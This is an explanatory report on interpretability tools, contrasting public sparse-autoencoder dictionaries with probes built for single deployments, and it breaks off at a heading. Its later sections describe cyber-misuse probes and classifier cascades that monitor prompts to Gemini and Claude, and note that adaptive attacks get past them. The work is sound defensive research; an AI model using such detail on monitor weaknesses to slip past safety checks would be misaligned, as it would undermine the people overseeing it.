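# Interpretability tools for AI models: shared public dictionaries or tools built for each deployment

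## What interpretability tools do, and what makes one shared or specific to a deployment

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model while it works on a task. A large language model produces its output through a long series of calculations. Its developers can record every intermediate number, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Interpretability tools help people work out some of what they represent. For example, a tool might alert a company that a user's message has produced the internal pattern typical of requests for help with a cyberattack.

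An AI laboratory, regulator or charity that wants to fund interpretability tools has roughly two options. It can pay for a large general catalogue of what one model represents and publish it for everyone, or it can pay for small tools, each built for a single use of a model, such as screening for cyber misuse or checking medical answers. The choice depends on how the tools work.

### What the tools read

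A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks read from a running list of numbers for each token and add their results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. At any layer it is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added, so a tool can read the combined output of those layers in one place.

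A single neuron, the basic unit of an MLP, often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling each neuron with one concept isn't enough to read a model. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mix of the numbers) and letting the directions overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, an active feature looks faintly like its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*,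 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, separated a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

### Dictionaries and probes

For the separation, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The full set is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's public dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it supposedly represents. The two can differ, and people do mislabel latents.

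An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a list f with one number per latent:

f = gate(E x + b)

E is a table of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. The gate sets most entries of f to zero. One common version (TopK) keeps only the K largest values, and another (JumpReLU) keeps every value above a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few latents still active:

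x̂ = D f + c

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one. λ sets the penalty for each active latent. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find.

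Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and its SAE has four latents with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). People who have looked at the texts that activate them label them "heart disease", "car repair", "replacing a part" and "French". The encoder and decoder use the same directions, with no offsets, and every latent has a threshold of 0.5. In "the surgeon replaced the valve", the token "valve" has the activation (3, 2). Its dot products with the four directions are 3, −3, 2 and −2, so only "heart disease" and "replacing a part" pass the threshold, at strengths 3 and 2. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) to 2 × (0, 1) and recovers (3, 2) exactly. If a mechanic replaces the valve, the activation might be (−3, 2), and "car repair" is active instead of "heart disease". In a text about both subjects, their contributions to the first number would cancel to zero, which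 is the collision that superposition risks.

The token "patient" has the activation (3, 0.4). The 0.4 falls below the threshold, so the decoder returns (3, 0) and the squared error is 0.16. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. Keeping the weak latent would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.40, so a dictionary discards some information by design.

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) defines it as an imitation of a whole MLP that predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a wider set of units, few of which are active at once.

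Whether learned dictionaries are worth training is disputed, partly because a model's neurons need no extra training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The two were about equally easy to interpret from the texts that activated them most strongly, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret across the full range of activation strengths. The gap was widest for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for a matching unit and checked whether its strongest activation fell on the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder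 latents and almost never for neurons.

A probe is much simpler than any of these. It is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to detect one named property, using examples that people or another model have already labelled. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose probes screen prompts to Google's Gemini for cyber misuse, give the basic linear form. With x̄ as the average activation over all the tokens of a text, it amounts to

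score = sigmoid(w · x̄ + b)

where w is a learned direction, b a learned offset, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system flags the text if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the toy model, "valve" and "patient" average to (3, 1.2). A probe for "replacing a part" with w = (0, 2) and b = −1 gives sigmoid(1.4), or about 0.80. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no cost. In return it gives one score for one property, and someone had to think of that property beforehand.

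### Scoring a dictionary

Research on dictionaries often uses three measures. The first is L0, the average number of latents active per token. In the toy example, "valve" activated two latents and "patient" activated one, so L0 is 1.5.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error from guessing the average activation every time. For the two toy tokens, that guess is (3, 1.2), and its squared error is 0.64 on each token, or 1.28 in total. The SAE's total error was 0.16, so its FVU is 0.16 / 1.28, or 12.5%. Some papers report the complement, variance explained, which here is 87.5%. Allowing more active latents usually lowers the FVU, so an FVU is hard to interpret without the L0.

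Loss recovered tests whether the reconstruction is good enough for the model itself to use. Researchers replace the real activation with the rebuilt one, let the model carry on, and measure how well it predicts the next token. The usual score for that is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. They compare the result with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

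If the normal loss is 2.0, replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.4, then the dictionary has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 increase, or 95%. This percentage can make a dictionary look better than it is, because zeros damage the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. McDougall and colleagues instead report the increase in loss from using the reconstruction, which here would be 0.4.

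A reconstruction with a lower FVU can still change the model's predictions more. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and trained a single linear correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with a transcoder in place, although the neurons' FVU was much higher. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently makes no difference to what the model does. A good score on any of these measures also doesn't prove that a dictionary is useful. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging them.

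### Four layers that can be shared or specific

A working interpretability system has four layers, and each can have a different owner, so one tool can be partly shared and partly specific to a deployment.

Access software is the lowest layer of interpretability tooling. It runs a model, copies out the activations at a chosen point and, if needed, writes altered ones back. One open library can do this for many models with public weights, but a company that serves a private model to millions of users may need its own version inside its serving system.

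Google's trained dictionaries cover every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3. Google trained them on text from the same broad mix it used to train the models, while a deployment-specific dictionary is trained on only one kind of text.

The third layer is the descriptions of latents. Because a dictionary can have a million latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions, basing each one on passages that activate the latent and passages that do not. A model then tests the description by using it alone to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The choice of passages matters a great deal, since a latent can seem to represent one thing in web text and another in a specialist's files.

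The top layer consists of the monitors that run in a product. Each monitor combines a probe or a chosen set of latents with a threshold and a rule for what happens when the score crosses that threshold.

A tool can combine shared and deployment-specific parts. For example, a user can keep a public dictionary and rewrite only its descriptions. But each dictionary applies to one place in one model, and each description applies to one dictionary, so a user who replaces the dictionary must also write new descriptions.

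### One hospital's options

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose open model, on its own machines. The model powers an assistant in the hospital's patient record system. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with the assistant, mostly to find information and draft documents. The hospital has the model's weights, so it could in principle read the activations. It might want to know, for example, whether the assistant relies on a patient's race where it should not.

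If someone has published a dictionary for a model, a team deploying that model can start examining its internals without training anything. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did this with Google's earlier public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge notes through them and searched for the latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The top latent responded to phrases such as "African American", and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they turned it up, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so a reviewer reading only the text would have missed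 its influence, which is a strong case for examining a model's internals. Switching the latent off reduced bias in a simple exercise but not reliably on realistic clinical tasks.

The public descriptions were less useful. One latent, labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, fired on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" and turned out to concern blood flow and dialysis. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from clinical notes. A hospital using the free dictionary would probably have to pay for this step.

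It could also train its own dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's public ones at every level of L0. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur, where the public dictionary had latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". The gain may not carry over fully to a ward, because about 183,000 of the examples came from medical entrance exams, and exam questions read very differently from discharge notes.

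If the hospital already knows what it is looking for, a probe may be enough. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes and public dictionaries identified which of 17 disease groups a discharge note belonged to, using up to 8,617 notes. They measured AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random note from the right group above a random note from elsewhere, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes reached 0.90–0.93 on ten of the eleven open models tested. The best single dictionary latent reached 0.80–0.92 on the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 on the Gemma models. The latent is easier to inspect, but the researchers needed the same expert diagnosis codes to select it as to train the probe, so the hospital has to find labelled notes for either method.

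Many hospitals have none of these options. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) covers health system leaders' reactions to a link between OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used record system. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can only send and receive text. It cannot read the model's activations, so a public dictionary for some other model is of little direct use to it, and any monitor has to come from the developer or from someone to whom the developer gives access.

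One hospital can decide these matters based on its own budget and concerns. A laboratory, regulator or funder has to decide for many deployments at once, often of the same model, which of the four layers to pay for in common and which to leave to each deployment. The work on a shared dictionary is done only once, but every user gets its gaps as well as its findings. A tool built for one deployment can fit that deployment's data closely, though the work may have to start again for the next one.

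## How a public dictionary is built, published and hosted

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far. The suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who builds a public dictionary must follow much the same steps as Google, usually on a smaller scale.

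### Choosing where to read

The builders first decide how many places in the model to cover. McDougall and colleagues chose three sites in every layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both add their results. They also trained transcoders for every MLP. At each site they trained SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and about 260,000 latents, and for each width they trained one SAE with a target of 10 active latents per token and another with a target of 100. The 27B model has 62 layers, so these SAEs alone number 62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744. The team adapted these to make a separate set for the chat-tuned version of the model.

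They trained a wider range of dictionary sizes at four layers, between 25% and 85% of the way through each model, with up to about a million latents for the residual stream. They also repeated one setting with different random seeds so that users can see how much of a dictionary depends on chance.

No single width suits every purpose, because a wider dictionary makes finer distinctions but takes longer to search. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of three sizes for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about a million latents, had one latent for San Francisco. The largest, with 34 million, had eleven more specific ones in its place.

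Covering every layer takes more compute. In most earlier work on modern models, researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at a single layer, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*, their paper on Google's first suite, for Gemma 2. One layer is enough to look up what the model represents at that point, but to follow a calculation from the question to the answer, researchers also need the layers in between.

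### Collecting and storing activations

The builders then run billions of tokens of text through the model and save the activations at each site. For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text, shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, and rescaled them to a standard average size. Activation sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, so without rescaling, settings that worked at one layer would often fail at the next. The second suite largely kept this method.

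The activation files are very large. A residual stream activation in Gemma 3 27B is a list of 5,376 numbers, according to the model printout in Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*. At four bytes per number, each token takes up 21,504 bytes. Most SAEs in the first Gemma Scope suite were trained on 8 billion tokens. Storing activations for that many tokens from one site in one layer of the 27B model would take about 172 terabytes. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for all of Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first suite.

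Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations instead of running the model again whenever they needed them, because they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. The savings added up because they planned to train many SAEs on the same activations and retrain them whenever they wanted. A team that knows its exact settings in advance, or has little fast disk space, might do better to generate activations during training.

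Disks can't read the files back fast enough to keep up with training, because an SAE is so small next to a language model that each training step finishes quickly. Training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B required more than a gigabyte of data per second. The team had several training jobs draw on one shared buffer, so each read from disk served all of them.

### Training

One SAE doesn't take long to train. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. The first suite took a lot of compute because it had over 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity setting.

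Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the total compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The comparison excludes the compute for generating the distillation labels, the outputs of another model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The total covers dictionaries for the 2B model and a few layers of the 27B model as well as the 9B model. The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 reports only the storage and a total of more than a trillion trained parameters, without a comparable compute percentage.

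A simple count shows how the total gets so high. For activations of n numbers, an SAE with M latents has M × n weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or about 2Mn. For a million-latent SAE on the 27B model, that is

2 × 1,048,576 × 5,376 ≈ 11.3 billion

This SAE covers a single layer but has about 40% as many parameters as the entire model. Google trained twelve SAEs of this size for the base 27B model (four layers at three levels of sparsity), totaling about 135 billion parameters.

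The second suite also changed the loss. With a fixed charge for each active latent, the builders have to find by trial and error which charge gives the L0 they want. McDougall and colleagues set a target number of active latents, L*, and penalised the distance from it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (2 / L*) × (number of active latents − L*)²

Another penalty discouraged latents that were active too often. In its aggressive form, it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also used Matryoshka training, in which the first latents in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well by themselves. Common, important concepts therefore tend to come early in the dictionary.

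### Dictionaries that span several layers

Separate SAEs for each layer can list the same concept repeatedly and miss one that the model spreads over several layers. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes two tools that span layers. In a crosscoder, each latent takes its value from one layer and helps rebuild the activations at that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLP outputs.

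Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of memory and computation because each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it helps to rebuild. With L layers and the same number of latents at each, the decoder has to cover L(L + 1)/2 pairs of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so ordinary transcoders for it need 26 decoder tables, while a cross-layer transcoder with as many latents per layer needs 351. A model with 52 layers would need 1,378, almost four times as many, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The amount of computation grows just as fast if the software multiplies every latent by each of its directions.

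Most of that multiplication is by zero, since only a few latents are active at once. McDougall and colleagues adapted sparse kernels, software that looks up only the directions of the active latents. They report that this makes computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team split them across many chips.

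It isn't clear how much the released tools benefited from this. According to an appendix, the team wrote the kernels for a variant of TopK and didn't find it worthwhile to extend them to JumpReLU, the only type in the final release. But the appendix also describes training multi-layer tools with the TopK variant and then converting them to JumpReLU. The linear growth is probably best read as what the method can achieve, not as a measurement of the whole suite.

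The team also saved time by starting each multi-layer tool from SAEs it had already trained, leaving out latents that closely matched one from an earlier layer. Even so, the crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

### Scoring and describing the latents

Before publishing, the builders measure how well each SAE reconstructs activations. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, drawn from the same broad mix of text as the training data. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the dictionary would work on specialized text such as a hospital's discharge notes.

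They also depend on which activations the builders leave out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recalculated the FVU of 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text and tested six more from Qwen-Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen-Scope's developers had filtered out extremely large activations during training but hadn't specified the threshold, which can greatly affect the FVU. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times the usual size. Because FVU uses squared errors, that token contributes about ten times as much variation as the other 999 together. A dictionary that reconstructed only the giant activations would have an FVU of about 9%, which looks excellent, but it would be useless on ordinary text.

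Google also tested its automatically written descriptions on new passages. Latents that were active less often tended to have slightly better descriptions. Wider SAEs and higher L0s improved reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable the latents were.

Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage that activated a latent fitted the latent's description. For the latents they studied closely, the strongest activations fitted very well and weak ones less so. The researchers found it harder to test whether a latent is active every time its concept appears, which matters a lot for safety. A latent labelled "scam emails" might be active only on scams, miss most of them, and still score well on the usual tests.

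Users can also find latents without the descriptions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) explains how to collect examples with and without some property and look for the latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. This avoids errors from bad descriptions but, like training a probe, needs labelled examples.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To check for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

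About 65% of the dictionary's 34 million latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working latents.

Concepts that appeared more often in text were much more likely to have their own latent. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements usually didn't. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent if it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion working latents. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, such a dictionary would have about 11 trillion weights, or 400 times as many as the whole model.

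The compute needed for training grows faster than the number of latents. It is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, and if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the tokens must increase in proportion to the latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 80 times as much text and over 6,000 times the compute. Anthropic concluded that finding a full set of features with its 2024 methods would take vastly more compute than training the model did. Better methods may reduce the compute needed, but a public dictionary will have gaps for the foreseeable future.

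A dictionary can capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. But someone who searches the descriptions for "New York City" won't find it.

For a funder choosing between general and specific tools, it matters whether a concept must be common in the SAE's training text or in the language model's training text to get a latent. A hospital can get more medical latents by training the SAE on medical text if the SAE's text is what matters, but can do much less if it's the language model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which it was, because the two sets of text were so similar. The disease latents in O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs suggest that the SAE's text matters at least partly.

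### Publishing and hosting

Google published the weights of Gemma Scope 2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products, as long as they credit the source.

Most people who want to explore a dictionary use Neuronpedia, a free website that shows a page for each latent with its description and the passages that activate it most strongly. Visitors can search the descriptions, enter their own text to see which latents it activates, or turn a latent up and see how the model's answers change. Researchers can also download the data in bulk. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used SAEs, activations and descriptions from the site to compare latents across six models, which avoided most of the work of training SAEs.

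Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players explained the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that about half of the players' roughly 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. He dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers. A year later he released the site's code and data, so a company can now run a private copy with its own model and dictionaries. The site covered 11 models then and now lists 40. It holds over five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, and users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions. This is far less than the 110 petabytes of data behind Gemma Scope 2, because the site doesn't need the activations used to train the SAEs.

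Running costs are harder to establish. In early 2024 Lin asked for $250,000 on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, to keep Neuronpedia going for a year. Servers and databases would cost $3,000–5,000 a month, at most about a quarter of the total. Contractors would cost another $3,000 a month, and nearly all the rest was for Lin's living costs and taxes. He was working more than 70 hours a week, had run out of grant money and was paying the bills himself. Lin has since closed the request as out of date. At the time, the site mostly served GPT-2 Small, which can run on ordinary processors, so its computing costs are probably much higher now.

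Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund, none of which is a government body. Anthropic also supplies several of the tools that the site features most prominently. Many of the newer tools aren't dictionaries. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the main additions in 2026 included a catalogue of attention heads and a method for turning activations directly into text. A funder who pays for a large dictionary today therefore takes the risk that researchers will no longer want dictionaries in a few years.

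### Which models have a public dictionary

Alibaba's Qwen-Scope is the closest counterpart to Google's suites. It covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, and has SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. Six of the seven are base models, which haven't been tuned to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three smaller Qwen3 models. It also uses public training text, whereas Google and Alibaba used private data, which outsiders would need to repeat the work.

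Dictionaries for larger models come mostly from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It released one for Llama 3.3 70B in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* and two for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Neuronpedia hosts others by academic groups and individual researchers.

| Model | Largest size covered | Who trained the dictionary | What they released |
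|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | Goodfire | Two SAEs |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | Goodfire | One SAE |
| Qwen3.5 | 35B | Alibaba | Residual stream SAEs for every layer |
| Olmo 3 | 32B | Bartosz Cywinski | One SAE |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | Google | SAEs at three sites and transcoders, for every layer |
| gpt-oss | 20B | Andy Arditi | A set of SAEs |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | SAEs at three sites and transcoders |

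Models above about 35 billion parameters have only one or two public SAEs each. Collecting activations is only part of the difficulty. Goodfire gathered 3 billion of them overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, by adding a collection step to ordinary software for serving models. But that is less than half of what Google used for a typical SAE in its first suite, and a full suite would need activations from every layer.

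None of the 40 models on Neuronpedia is a closed flagship. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. Google's public dictionaries are for Gemma, not Gemini, and the gpt-oss dictionaries are for a model whose weights OpenAI released. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet came closest to a public dictionary for a closed flagship, but Sonnet was the company's medium-sized model, and Anthropic published examples of the dictionary's latents while withholding details such as the model's size. Outsiders couldn't have used even the complete dictionary without Sonnet's activations.

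## How a monitor for one deployment is built and run

Gemini has no public dictionary, but Google can read the model's activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their cyber-misuse probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on their work when it added misuse probes to its live products.

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the same text, which can be accurate but takes much more computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put separate language-model classifiers around Claude, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to run it. Later, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic's next system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*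 (2026), checks everything with a linear probe first and uses a more computationally demanding combination of probe and classifier as a second stage.

### Defining the harm and collecting examples

The builders first have to decide what counts as misuse, which is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for much the same thing. Kramár and colleagues used three main kinds of prompt. The first was attack prompts, which security experts selected and labelled. The second was "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or a request to check code for weaknesses. The experts labelled these too. The third was ordinary traffic with personal information removed. Without hard negatives in the data, a probe could score well by flagging everything about security, which would hinder the people who defend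 computer systems.

The training set had only 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack prompts and 41 conversations that turned malicious over several messages. The test sets had roughly 50,000 examples, mostly ordinary traffic and automatically generated variants of known attacks.

The team deliberately made the test data different from the training data. Ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and ordinary test prompts from another. Only the test sets included very long prompts, which the team made by placing a request among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

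### Training on stored activations

The team trained on stored activations, as Google did for Gemma Scope, but took them from only one layer, halfway up the model. Training used a small set of Google's AI chips, and testing could run on ordinary processors.

This routine works poorly for very long prompts because their activations overflow the chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

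### Why averaging fails on long prompts

A basic linear probe scores the average activation, which is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the system flags a prompt if its average score is above 0. A prompt with 20 harmful tokens and 10 others averages (80 − 10) / 30, or about 2.3, so the system flags it. If the same 20 tokens are mixed with 99,980 harmless ones, the average is (80 − 99,980) / 100,000, or about −1, so the system doesn't flag the prompt.

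An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns how much weight to give each token. This can have limited effect, since the long prompt in the example still scores −0.98 even if each harmful token counts 20 times as much as a harmless one.

The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score instead of the average:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it. Each vₕ is a learned direction, called a head, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. With one head, the example prompt scores 4 at either length, because adding harmless text doesn't lower the highest score.

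But with a maximum, a single harmless token that scores high can set off the alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 50,000 scores 3. A harmless 30-token prompt then has a 0.06% chance of setting off the alarm, while a harmless 100,000-token prompt has an 86% chance. For most of their experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. With equal weights, one such token among nine ordinary tokens scoring −1 each gives an average of (3 − 9) / 10 = −0.6, which doesn't set off the alarm, while a run of ten harmful tokens still averages 4.

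The results on long prompts follow the same pattern:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
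| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The compute-intensive training on long prompts gave slightly better accuracy than the rolling design, but most of the improvement came from changing how the probe combines its token scores. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best had an overall error of 2.5% and also relied on maxima.

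### Setting the threshold

The overall error in the table is a weighted average of the error rates on the test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. The team set each probe's threshold to minimise the same kind of weighted error on separate validation data.

Ordinary prompts get so much weight because they far outnumber attacks. The rolling probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. If a service received 10 million short prompts a day, of which 1,000 were attacks, the probe would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day and 914 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real.

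The weights are a policy decision, and they change the results a great deal. In an earlier version, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the rolling design falsely flagged only 0.2% of short ordinary prompts, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. A company that serves security professionals might reasonably want different weights from one that runs a homework helper, even if both use the same model and probe.

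### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

With so many false alarms, it makes little sense to block a user whenever the probe's score is slightly too high. A cascade uses two thresholds. If the score is below the lower one, the system lets the prompt through, and if it is above the upper one, the system flags it. A language model decides the cases in between. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a recipe request that scores 0.01 passes at once, an obvious attack that scores 0.97 triggers the alarm, and a question about the Equifax breach that scores 0.4 goes to the language model. The average cost per prompt is

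cost = cost of probe + (share sent on × cost of language model)

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then use the probe instead for the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, working inwards from both ends. At each step, they move whichever threshold adds the least error per language-model call avoided.

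Adding a probe sometimes lowers the error, because the probe is right on some prompts that the language model gets wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, wrongly flagged 14.1% of the short hard negatives, while the rolling probe flagged 6.7%. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate cascade sent fewer than one prompt in ten to Flash (the paper gives about 8% in one place and 3% in another). Sending more increased both the error and the cost.

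### How well the probes worked

A probe alone cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model monitor. It was slightly less accurate, with an overall error of 2.6% for the rolling design, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty ranges are wide and many of them overlap, so more data could easily change the accuracy ranking, but the difference in cost is far too large to be reversed.

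Some of the uncertainty comes from chance in training. Each probe starts from random weights set by a number called a seed, so different seeds give different probes. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on the validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by 0.3 points or less for half of the designs. Switching from the plain linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points. Often another of the 100 seeds would have done much better on the test data, but it hadn't scored best on the validation data. Better validation data might therefore help more than extra training runs.

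The probes are still weak against people who adapt their attacks to get past a monitor. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and the language-model monitors weren't secure against them either. Google's probes were also applied only to users' prompts, so they couldn't detect a harmful answer to a prompt that seemed harmless.

### Running a probe on live traffic

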